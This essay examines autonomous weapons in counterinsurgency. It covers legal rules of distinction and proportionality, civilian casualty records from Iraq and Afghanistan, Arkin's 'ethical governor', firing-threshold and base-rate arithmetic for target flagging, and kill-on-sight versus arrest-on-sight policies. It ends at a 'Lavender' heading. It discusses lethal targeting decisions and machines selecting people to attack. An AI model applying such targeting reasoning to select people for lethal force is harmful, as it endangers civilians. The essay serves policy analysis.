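# Autonomous weapons in counterinsurgency: civilian deaths, and whether to kill or arrest insurgents

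## What are autonomous weapons, and why is fighting insurgents a special case?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down missiles. A state fighting insurgents could send autonomous weapons into the villages and city districts where it now sends soldiers. An insurgency is an organised armed revolt whose fighters usually live among civilians and wear no uniform. Counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat it. Many civilians have died in such wars, some because soldiers mistook them for fighters and others because they were too near one. People disagree about whether using machines would lead to more or fewer of these deaths. They also disagree about whether a machine should kill or arrest an insurgent it finds, because a soldier can justify killing by the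 danger to his own life, and that justification doesn't apply to a machine.

### Autonomous, remotely operated, AI-assisted

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as weapons that, once a person switches them on, select targets and apply force to them on their own. The weapon's sensors trigger a strike when what they measure (heat, shape, speed, a radar signature) matches a stored "target profile", so the person who activates it does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or when or where. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on a ship's deck that can detect an incoming missile and open fire faster than a sailor could decide to. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, groups Phalanx with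 automatic sentry guns and Israel's Iron Dome, and observes that a human supervisor can hardly keep pace with such systems, even with an off switch.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC points out that a landmine meets it, because the victim's step sets off the explosion. The definition excludes a drone that only steers itself or locks on to a target a human has already picked.

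A remotely operated weapon also has nobody on board, but a person chooses each target from a distance. Most armed drones are remotely operated, including the American MQ-9 Reaper, whose crew sits in a ground station, watches a video feed and decides when to fire a missile.

AI-assisted targeting is software that finds or ranks possible targets for humans, who then decide whether to attack. One example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps analysts pick out possible targets from drone and satellite imagery. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists such software separately from autonomous weapons and warns that people may rely on its output too much. If an officer approves every name on a machine's list after a glance, the officer still formally decides, but the arrangement differs little from an autonomous weapon.

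### How far full autonomy has gone

Apart from mines, militaries have so far used autonomous weapons for only a narrow range of tasks. According to the ICRC, they fire at missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where civilians do not go or are kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and a human can nearly always stop them. Hardly any of these conditions would hold in a counterinsurgency.

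Weapons that find and attack people on their own are much newer. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya's civil war had hunted down retreating fighters the year before with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish whether any of these weapons had killed a person on its own. A more explicit account came out in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test some two years earlier on the front line near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's retelling, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent out ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode". The drones had no data link and sent back no video. They used onboard AI to search the area and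 attack what they found, and no human chose any of the targets. Pilots later inspected the area with ordinary drones and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The account comes from one man, who makes and supplies drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it, and that Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Even if every detail is right, the test provides almost no evidence about accuracy. Its operators had set the drones to treat everything in a patch of front line as the enemy, which is about the easiest identification task in war, and without video nobody could check whether any of the soldiers were wounded or surrendering.

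In mid-November 2026, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) added one more incident in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a Russian drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July. Both of these attacks were part of a war between two states, and the fighting in Libya was between rival armies. There is almost no public record of autonomous weapons being used against insurgents. The evidence about counterinsurgency comes almost entirely from soldiers, crewed aircraft and remotely operated drones, so we have to consider how much of each finding would still hold for autonomous weapons.

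### Fighters without uniforms

Soldiers can identify enemy fighters by their uniforms. When fighters don't wear uniforms, a force has to infer who they are from what people do and what others report about them, such as a man digging beside a road at night, a phone that keeps turning up near ambushes, or a neighbour's accusation. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and the neighbour may have a grudge. Every attack on a person therefore risks misidentification, meaning that the force mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

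Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a study for the ICRC, writes that when people are "farmers by day and fighters by night", civilians are more often attacked by mistake, and soldiers run a greater risk of being attacked by someone they took for a civilian. A soldier can lower the risk of killing a farmer by waiting until he is sure who the person is, but he may be killed while he waits. Replacing the soldier with a machine removes the danger to him but does not by itself resolve the uncertainty about who is a fighter.

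### The legal terms

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict, including conflicts between a state and an organised armed group. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in the debate over autonomous weapons.

- **Distinction.** A force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** A force may not launch an attack if the civilian harm it should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. The rule tolerates some civilian deaths, and it judges an attacker by what was foreseeable beforehand.
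- **Precautions.** A force must do everything feasible to verify its target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, military considerations included, so a patrol under fire may have to verify less than a drone crew with an hour to watch.

All three require human judgement, and with an autonomous weapon people have to make that judgement before the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues that when commanders activate the weapon, they must be satisfied that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This is manageable for a radar station, which will still be a radar station an hour later, but a person who is a lawful target can become legally protected within seconds.

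One way civilians lose protection from attack is by participating directly in hostilities, and they lose it only for as long as they do so. The treaties do not define direct participation. Melzer proposes three tests, all of which an act must meet. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or things. It must cause that harm directly. It must also be designed to support one party to the conflict against another. The ICRC's example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base shows that intent can decide whether he may be attacked. He is a lawful target during the theft if he is stealing them to aid the enemy, but not if he wants them for personal gain.

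On Melzer's reading, a civilian also loses protection while preparing for the act, travelling to it and returning from it, but regains it afterwards. Members of an organised armed group whose continuous function is to fight remain open to attack for as long as they keep that role. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is a civilian. This guidance states the ICRC's view and binds no government. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts it with the approach in the US Defense Department's law of war manual.

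A fighter also regains protection from attack once he is hors de combat (out of the fight), meaning that he has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become defenceless through wounds or sickness.

### A man with a rifle on a village road

Suppose a man is walking along a village road with a rifle on his shoulder, in a district where insurgents are active. The rifle alone does not show whether he is fighting for them. He may be on his way home from an ambush, in which case he is still taking a direct part in hostilities. He may also be guarding sheep, or belong to a village militia that the government armed.

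Once a force has concluded that a person is an insurgent, it could follow one of two rules. Kill-on-sight gives it standing permission to attack him with lethal force. Arrest-on-sight requires it to detain him, and allows lethal force only if he resists dangerously or threatens life.

Suppose a patrol recognises the man from a photograph. Under a kill-on-sight rule, the soldiers may shoot him without warning from behind a wall 300 metres away. They may not shoot if he is already hors de combat (out of the fight), or if the shot would break another rule, for instance by putting too many bystanders at risk. An autonomous weapon under the same rule would compare its camera image with a stored profile and fire if the two matched.

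Under arrest-on-sight, the patrol has to go closer. The soldiers block the road, shout to the man to put his rifle down, and search and bind him if he obeys. They may fire if he swings the rifle towards them, but he and any friends in the nearest house have a moment in which they could fire first. A machine could hover above him, play the order through a loudspeaker and hold its fire even while he shot at it, because he could destroy only equipment. A person or another machine would still have to come and take him away. The machine's software would also have to interpret his response, and the ICRC warns that a soldier laying down his weapon to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it.

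The photograph may have been misleading. If the man was a shepherd, a force with orders to kill on sight has killed him and will quite possibly record him as a dead insurgent. If its orders were to arrest on sight, he has spent a night in a cell, provided that he understood the shouting and did not run.

### Attacks, and deaths per attack

For a whole campaign, a simple identity links such scenes to the total number of civilians killed:

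civilian deaths caused by a force = number of attacks × average civilian deaths per attack

This is true by definition and settles nothing on its own, but it is useful because praise for a weapon's precision concerns only the second factor, while the number of civilians the force kills in a district depends on both. An "attack" here is any occasion when the force fires on a target, including the many that harm no civilians. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC counts each instance in which the weapon selects and engages a person or object as an attack, so one launch of ten drones may amount to ten attacks. The deaths include bystanders and people the force attacked by mistake, whatever its own reports call them, but not civilians killed by insurgents.

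An increase in attacks can outweigh a fall in civilian deaths per attack, as some invented figures show. A force that attacks 100 times in a year and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per attack kills 50. If machines replace its soldiers and deaths per attack halve to 0.25, 100 attacks kill 25 civilians, but 300 attacks kill 75. At 200 attacks, the toll is the same as before. More generally, if deaths per attack fall to a fraction *r* of their old level, the toll falls only if the number of attacks grows by a factor of less than 1/*r*.

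Removing soldiers may well push the two factors in opposite directions. Deaths per attack may fall, because no soldier has to shoot early to save himself, but they may rise instead if the machine is worse than a soldier at telling a shepherd from an insurgent. The number of attacks may rise, because attacking no longer endangers the government's own people. Arresting insurgents instead of killing them also affects the number of attacks. Detaining an insurgent without firing a shot adds nothing to that number, so a policy of arrest on sight could lower the death toll even if the weapons and the quality of identification stayed the same.

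## How many civilians die because soldiers protect themselves, and would machines spare them?

Machines could lower civilian deaths per attack by taking soldiers out of danger, but by how much depends on how many civilians have died because soldiers were protecting themselves. The best records, from the American-led wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, are poor. They mostly count casualties, meaning, in military usage, the dead and the wounded together. Reliable numbers for Afghanistan start only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the US Joint Staff. Type Investigations' *America's Afghan Victims* (2013) calls the coalition's tracking "woefully incomplete" even after the coalition had set up a unit to do it. The records below also leave out most civilian casualties in Afghanistan,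 because insurgents caused more than 80% of them, according to a figure cited in *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019).

### How soldiers came to kill civilians

About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan were people mistaken for combatants, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the American military. About as many were bystanders near a genuine target.

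In one of CNA's cases, in Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at a mountain observation post saw what they took for four men digging and moving rocks on a ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day of the previous week, and had attacked from near that ridge before. None of the figures wore a woman's headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence, which killed one girl and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. In another case, in February 2010, a man climbed out of a ditch a few minutes after a firefight, holding what looked like a weapon, and a sniper shot him. Afghan policemen posted with the snipers then realised he was a local farmer.

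In Iraq, most of the civilians whom US forces harmed during the insurgency were in or near cars. Soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy would signal an approaching driver to stop, then fire warning shots, and then fire at the vehicle in case he was a suicide bomber. The US military calls this escalation of force. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis counts more than 500 civilian casualties from it in the first half of 2005 alone. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or near convoys in leaked US military logs for 2004 to 2009, a count that Truthout republished. Channel 4 (2010) reported that these incidents killed 681 civilians, some 80% of everyone who died in them, and wounded another 2,218. Most incidents harmed nobody, and about one civilian died for every 20 incidents, but soldiers killed four times as many civilians this way as people they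 listed as insurgents.

The reasons recorded in the files for these shootings are often mundane. One driver had cataracts and failing brakes. In February 2005, an American officer fired on an Iraqi who drove a Chevrolet in between two Bradley armoured vehicles. The officer explained in a sworn statement, included in the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* (2007), that in over a month in Iraq he had never seen a car try to pass a Bradley.

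Troops under fire also called in aircraft. In 2008 Human Rights Watch blamed large numbers of civilian casualties in Afghanistan on the American practice of combining light ground forces with overwhelming airpower. In May 2009, US aircraft supporting troops in a battle in Farah province killed at least 26 civilians, by the US military's estimate. From 2009 on, however, air strikes accounted for only 6% of the casualties that the NATO-led coalition, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), caused among women and children, and about 16% of those among men, according to research summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Shows Air Strike Casualties Comparatively Low*. Air strikes may have accounted for a higher share of deaths, because a bomb is more likely than a bullet to kill several people at once.

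Some soldiers killed civilians on purpose. At Haditha in November 2005, US Marines killed 24 Iraqis after a roadside bomb killed a Marine. Nobody knows what share of civilian deaths such crimes make up, partly because so few cases reached a court. Amnesty International (2016) examined Afghanistan from 2009 to 2013 and found that in most cases relatives had no way to get justice, even where the evidence pointed to an unlawful killing.

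### How much of it comes from fear

None of these sources records how many casualties came from soldiers' fear for their lives, so any figure depends on assumptions. Casualties from self-protection also overlap with those from misidentification, since a soldier who fears for his life may shoot a harmless driver he suspects is a bomber.

In Afghanistan, CNA attributes half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused to misidentification. CNA writes that these mistakes often involved a judgement that the person threatened the force, while others came from attaching intelligence to the wrong man, which can happen on a carefully planned raid. If a perceived threat played a part in between half and nine tenths of the misidentifications, it contributed to 25 to 45% of all the casualties. The other half were bystanders, some of them hit when troops under attack shot back or called for a bomb.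 If that was true of between a tenth and a half of the bystanders, it adds another 5 to 25 percentage points. Danger to soldiers would then have contributed to between 30 and 70% of the civilian casualties. For Iraq in 2005, when shootings at checkpoints and convoys were the main cause, the share was probably above half.

The ranges are wide because the inputs are guesses. Even a precise figure would be closer to an upper limit on the deaths machines could prevent than to a forecast. A machine guarding a convoy of soldiers would still have to protect their lives. If machines ran a checkpoint without soldiers, a bomber could still kill the families waiting in the queue. A machine might also mistake a sickle for a rifle, even without fear.

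### The restrictions of 2009

Afghanistan provides some evidence on whether soldiers could have held their fire more often. A few weeks after the Farah strikes, General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF and set out to reduce civilian deaths, which he thought were losing the war. He later said that his troops had shot "an amazing number of people", none of whom, to his knowledge, had proved to be a threat. He limited air strikes and issued directives meant to spare soldiers from having to fire at oncoming cars. Planners placed snipers in advance so that a patrol in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff watched villages to learn what ordinary activity looked like before anyone had to judge whether a man with a shovel was suspicious.

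Civilian casualties from escalation of force fell by half after the new directives, according to research that Shortland and colleagues cite. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that ISAF caused fewer civilian casualties overall, and fewer per air strike that harmed civilians. It found "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness or increase in friendly force casualties." CNA's later report repeats this finding, but Larry Lewis wrote both reports, so they amount to one analysis. The public versions do not show the underlying data.

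Many soldiers did not believe it. John Nagl, a retired US Army officer and well-known writer on counterinsurgency, complained that McChrystal's guidance had limited units' ability to call in aircraft or artillery even while the enemy was shooting at them. When General David Petraeus took over in 2010, he kept the aim of minimizing civilian deaths but stressed the obligation to protect ISAF's troops, and Nagl credited him with restoring firepower "to its proper place". Total military deaths don't show who was right. More American soldiers died in 2009 and 2010 than in earlier years, but there were also many more of them in the country, and they were moving into Kandahar and Helmand, where the insurgents were strong. Some soldiers may well have died for lack of an airstrike that the old rules would have allowed, but the totals would not reveal this.

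Rules can also be loosened, as when the United States relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. Crawford found in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* that the number of civilians killed in US-led air strikes rose by 330% between the last year of the Obama administration and the last full year of data under Trump. That rise reflects more strikes as well as looser rules for each.

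The 2009 episode implies that orders and training alone can prevent a good part of the deaths that self-protection causes, so a new machine should be compared with well-trained soldiers under strict rules, not with the soldiers of 2005. But strict rules met resistance because soldiers bore the risk, or believed they did. A commander who used machines in their place could keep the rules strict without facing that complaint.

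### Arkin's case for machines that wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. His argument, presented in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and later papers, runs roughly as follows.

1. Soldiers often cannot tell whether a person is a fighter, and waiting to find out may kill them.
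2. A machine has no life to lose, so a commander can order it to hold fire whenever identification is uncertain.
3. A machine can also look for better evidence in ways that would be reckless for a soldier. It can go up to the person, wait, and let him shoot at it.
4. Designers can leave out fear, anger and the desire for revenge, and can in time give the machine better sensors than human eyes and ears.
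5. Soldiers break the laws of war often enough that a machine could do better without being perfect.
6. If it does better, using it saves civilian lives, and there may even be a moral duty to use it.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin sums up the second and third steps as replacing "shoot first, ask questions later" with "first do no harm".

Some arithmetic shows why these two steps could matter so much. Let *p* be the probability that a person in view is an insurgent. Let *C* be the weight that a force gives to killing a civilian, *S* the weight of what it loses if it holds fire and an insurgent shoots, and *M* the military cost of letting him get away. The expected cost of firing is then (1 − *p*) × *C*, and the expected cost of holding fire is *p* × (*S* + *M*). Firing looks like the better choice when

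*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S* + *M*)

If a soldier's life and a civilian's life count the same (*C* = *S* = 1) and an insurgent's escape counts for a quarter as much, the soldier fires once he is 44% sure. If a cheap machine takes his place, *S* drops to almost nothing and the threshold rises to 80%. The weights are invented, and soldiers don't calculate a threshold in combat. The legal presumption that a doubtful person is a civilian ought to keep a soldier's threshold well above 44%, though a man who expects to be shot in the next second may not apply it. Still, the formula shows that replacing the soldier lowers *S* and leaves the other weights unchanged.

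The second and third steps apply to any weapon without a crew on board. A robot operated from a bunker can wait and take fire as well as an autonomous one. Only the fourth step favours autonomy itself, because a human operator can still be angry or jump to conclusions. Arkin's example of jumping to conclusions is "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect. He cites it as one reason the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

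#### The ethical governor

Arkin's group designed software to show how a machine might be made to hold its fire. The group called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes attacks. It blocks an attack unless the robot's certainty about the target exceeds a threshold set before the mission, the laws of war and the rules of engagement don't prohibit it, and a human commander has ordered this kind of attack. It then searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians, and cancels the attack if even that would do more harm than the importance of the target justifies.

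The group tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The software found a bomb release point that spared both buildings, and allowed the strike even though the people in the taxi might die.

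The governor relies on the robot's sensors to identify fighters and does not check the degree of certainty they report. Its designers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. If the sensors had identified the girls in Kunar as armed men with 95% certainty, the governor could have allowed the attack. The argument for waiting depends heavily on how often a machine would make such errors, which is a separate problem.

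#### The survey of 2006

Arkin supports his fifth step, that soldiers set a low standard, mainly with a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* (2007), the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between late August and early October 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreating civilians.

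These answers are alarming, but they are weaker evidence than Arkin needs. The survey covered insults, blows, broken property and attitudes, but not how many civilians the respondents had killed. Officials told HuffPost that they had chosen the units exposed to the most combat, so the results don't describe the average soldier. The figures also differ between accounts. Arkin writes that 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian, which implies that 55% would. A table in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% instead of 55% for the same survey.

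Warner and colleagues also found that soldiers' conduct can improve quickly. They studied an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose officers led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about clips from war films such as *Platoon*. In an anonymous survey of 397 soldiers before the training, 13.6% reported having damaged property unnecessarily. Three months after the training, 5.0% of 421 soldiers did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers may simply have learned which answers to give. But if such short training achieved even half of this improvement, it can raise the standard of human conduct that a machine has to beat.

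#### Arkin's own limits

Arkin (2015) proposes his machines for narrow tasks such as clearing rooms or hunting snipers, and for high-intensity war between states, "not counterinsurgencies", because fewer civilians would be there. He supports a moratorium until researchers establish whether the humanitarian benefit is real. In a collection published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he judged that battlefield use of such ethical software was probably a decade or two away. He also wants the machines to work alongside soldiers rather than replace them, which is in tension with his main argument. If a squad is standing behind the robot, the squad is in danger for as long as the robot waits, so the formula must still include *S*.

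### What soldiers owe civilians, and what is left when they are gone

While Arkin is concerned with civilians, the philosopher Bradley Strawser (2010), in *Moral Predators*, bases his argument for uncrewed weapons on what a state owes its soldiers. His principle of unnecessary risk holds that a commander who orders someone to do something good must not expose that person to lethal danger that doesn't help achieve it. We would think badly of an officer who sent a soldier to defuse a bomb by hand when a working robot was available. Strawser concludes that if an uncrewed aircraft can carry out a justified mission as well as a piloted one, the state has a duty to use it.

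Strawser's argument applies only if the mission is justified and the uncrewed weapon is no worse at sparing civilians. He was defending remotely operated aircraft and set autonomous weapons aside. His principle therefore adds a reason to use an autonomous weapon only after someone has shown that it does not misidentify more people than a soldier would. CNA concludes that if autonomous weapons turned out to harm fewer civilians, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might require states to use them.

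Strawser's conditions leave open what to do when sparing a soldier does put civilians at greater risk. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, ranked the people whose lives a state fighting terrorists should try to spare. Its own civilians come first, followed by foreign civilians in territory it effectively controls, then its soldiers, and then foreign civilians elsewhere. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state owes him a justification for putting his life in danger. In their view, the state does not have the same responsibility for a terrorist's neighbours in a town it does not govern.

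Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009) that this ranking weakens the distinction between combatants and civilians, on which the laws of war depend and which applies regardless of nationality. They imagined that fighters from Lebanon had seized a kibbutz in northern Israel, and varied the civilians caught among them, from Israeli citizens to foreign volunteers to Lebanese villagers. They held that soldiers should take the same care and accept the same risk to themselves in every case. They did not ask soldiers to accept unlimited risk, and neither side gave a number for how much risk soldiers should accept.

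Much of this disagreement disappears in a civil war, because the government is fighting among its own citizens, whose lives even Kasher and Yadlin place above soldiers' lives. It matters mainly when a foreign army fights insurgents in another country, as the Americans did in Afghanistan. In the formula, the disagreement is over how much weight *S* may have relative to *C*. If a soldier's life counts three times as much as a foreign civilian's, the threshold for firing drops from 44% to about 24%.

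With no soldier present, *S* is close to zero on either view, so both sides arrive at the same 80%. Kasher and Yadlin rank a foreign civilian below a soldier, but on their ranking the civilian would surely come above a robot. The two sides still disagree about *M*, the harm of letting an insurgent go. If he escapes and later bombs a bus in the capital, his victims are the state's own civilians, whom Kasher and Yadlin rank highest. Someone who accepts their ranking could therefore still defend firing at a doubtful target, to protect future victims rather than a soldier. But this reason is much weaker than self-defence, because the man may never kill anyone, and the force could try to arrest him or may get another chance to stop him.

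### Compassion, costly machines and crews who are already safe

Human Rights Watch objected in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that replacing soldiers with machines removes compassion along with fear and anger. A soldier may choose not to shoot someone he could legally kill, or refuse his government's order to fire into a crowd. One of Arkin's own sources also supports this objection. The army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that only about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in an engagement. Other historians doubt the number, but any reluctance to kill also protects civilians. At My Lai in 1968, where American troops murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson rescued some of the survivors after landing between them and the troops.

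Arkin answers that the governor would block an order to attack a hospital every time, whereas a soldier might obey it. This is a fair reply for the crimes of an angry squad, which a machine has no motive to commit, but a poor one for crimes that a government orders, because whoever controls the software can change it. The prototype needed two people's permission to alter the rules drawn from the laws of war. A regime that wants a massacre can find two people, but without machines it would need hundreds of soldiers to cooperate. So autonomous weapons could plausibly reduce the number of small atrocities while making a very large one easier to carry out, and we cannot judge from the record of Iraq and Afghanistan which effect would be greater.

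Another objection is that commanders may be unwilling to sacrifice the machines. Armies defend expensive equipment, especially if an enemy could study its electronics. If losing the robot counts for as much in the earlier example as letting the insurgent escape, the threshold drops from 80% to 67%. Once insurgents learned that the machines would shoot back only at confirmed targets, they could destroy one after another from houses full of people, and the officer who had to replace the machines would soon ask for looser rules. CNA asks how to handle a machine's self-defence but does not answer the question. A state could settle it in advance by forbidding lethal force in defence of equipment alone. That rule would be far easier to keep for a quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars than for a Reaper that costs tens of millions.

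The most damaging evidence comes from people who already fight without personal danger. In February 2010 a US Special Forces team in Uruzgan province was waiting for daylight, with intelligence that an attack was coming. The crew of a Predator, a remotely operated aircraft, saw two large cars heading towards the team and followed them for about three and a half hours. In that time the cars changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, were joined by a third vehicle and drove to about 12 kilometres from the team. Analysts watching the same video at another site told the crew that there were children in the group. The commander on the ground never learned this, because he heard everything through the crew, who generally described what they saw as more threatening than the analysts did. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles with missiles and rockets, causing 23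 civilian casualties. The pilots broke off the attack when they saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

The people watching the video had the advantages Arkin wants machines to have, since they were in no danger and had hours to find out who was in the cars. They still got it wrong, and their low *S* did not help because their estimate of *p* was far too high. This was not an isolated case. CNA reports that drones in Afghanistan caused incidents with civilian casualties at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, and attributes this partly to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. Software that passes conclusions from one component to the next could distort them in much the same way.

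Uruzgan is still imperfect evidence about a war without soldiers, because the Predator crew, though safe themselves, were trying to protect a team on the ground. The commander approved the attack because he believed the cars threatened his men. If only machines had been in the valley, he could not have claimed self-defence against vehicles that were 12 kilometres away and not heading towards them. He could still have attacked under a kill-on-sight rule if he believed the passengers were insurgents. Under an arrest-on-sight rule, he would have had to stop the cars first, and someone would have seen the children.

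## Can a machine tell an insurgent from a civilian?

An autonomous weapon would have needed a better estimate of who was in the cars to avoid the mistake in Uruzgan. The accuracy of such an estimate depends partly on the software and partly on what is visible.

### What there is to recognise

Software can look for a weapon, a face on a list, a pattern of movement or a hostile act. Of these, only a hostile act is usually enough to make a person a lawful target.

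A rifle is fairly easy to find in a clear image, but the man holding it may be a civilian guarding sheep. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons, concedes that civilians in many civil wars need to carry arms. Maya Brehm went further in *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. She argued that a firearm does not show that its holder is a valid target, even when combined with data on his clothes, gestures, height and location.

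A face match can establish who a man is, but whether he is a lawful target depends on why he is on the list. If a neighbour with a grudge put him there, even flawless face recognition will find the wrong man. Lists also go out of date. In February 2026 an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that a US inquiry found the military's data still showed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, years after the two had become separate. Officials blamed the old data, not the technology. A list of insurgents can become outdated in the same way when a fighter quits or sells his phone.

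The United States used patterns of movement to choose targets for "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who behaved like militants but whose names nobody knew. Brehm objects that such patterns match the legal categories poorly and particularly disadvantage civilian men of military age. A pattern can justify looking more closely at someone, but the standard for killing him is much higher.

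Someone who is shooting at a patrol is taking a direct part in hostilities, whatever his name or usual occupation. But many hostile acts are hard to recognize by sight. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists serving as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to fighters and laying roadside bombs. Image recognition has improved quickly and will presumably keep improving, which should help a machine tell a sickle from a rifle. It will help much less when the difference isn't visible, as when a lookout looks the same on camera as a man phoning his brother.

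### Why most of the people flagged may be civilians

A system that classifies nearly everyone correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as insurgents. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 adults in a district are insurgents, and that a system scans all of them and flags 90% of the insurgents and 1% of the civilians. It would flag 90 insurgents and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so 52% of the people it flagged would be civilians.

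The manufacturer could truthfully say that this system classifies 98.9% of people correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify 99% correctly.

In general, if *b* is the share of insurgents in the population (the base rate), *d* the share of insurgents the system finds and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then

share of civilians among those flagged = (1 − *b*) × *f* / [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *d*]

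The table keeps *d* at 90% and varies the other two.

| Insurgents among 10,000 adults | 0.1% of civilians wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged | 5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 10% | 52% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 33% |

The system will flag more civilians than insurgents unless the percentage of civilians it wrongly flags is below, or barely above, the percentage of insurgents in the population. Finding more of the insurgents would make little difference, since civilians would still make up 50% of those flagged even if the system found all 100 insurgents.

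The base rate depends on where the system is used. If a patrol has just come under fire from a compound where half of the adults are insurgents, the same software would be wrong about only 1% of the people it flagged. Identifying insurgents is therefore far easier for a weapon that responds to an attack than for one that searches a district for named people or suspicious behaviour, even if both run the same software.

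In the original example, a flagged person has a 48% chance of being an insurgent. With the weights used earlier for illustration, a soldier who feared for his life would shoot once that chance reached 44%, while a machine, which has no life to protect, should not fire below 80%. A flag from this system should therefore lead to a further check.

### Ninety-nine deaths or ninety-nine arrests

If the force skips the second look and has orders to kill on sight, it kills the 99 civilians who were wrongly flagged, plus anyone standing too close to them. If its orders are to arrest on sight, it detains those 99 people instead and can release them once it has checked their stories.

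Releasing a civilian does not undo all the harm of an arrest. A farmer may lose his harvest while he waits, guards may beat him, and some states hold suspects for months without a hearing. Some arrests will also go wrong because the suspect runs or reaches for a gun. But if 3 of the 99 arrests end in a death, that is still 96 fewer deaths than under the other rule.

Arrest also gives the force a chance to discover its mistakes. A detainee can explain what he was doing on the road at night, and his employer can confirm it. If the force instead kills him and wrongly records him as an insurgent, the system's measured accuracy goes up. Software trained on such records would learn to repeat the error.

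Weaker evidence can justify an arrest than a killing, because a wrongful arrest does less harm. Suppose that a wrongful detention counts for a fiftieth of a wrongful death, and that letting an insurgent escape counts, as before, for a quarter of one. Ignoring the effort and risk of making the arrest, detaining someone is worthwhile if the probability that he is an insurgent exceeds about 7%. I would not want a government to apply that number mechanically, since at 7% it would be locking up about a dozen innocent people for each insurgent. A 48% probability, though, is well within the range that justifies stopping and questioning a suspect but not shooting him.

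### Lavender

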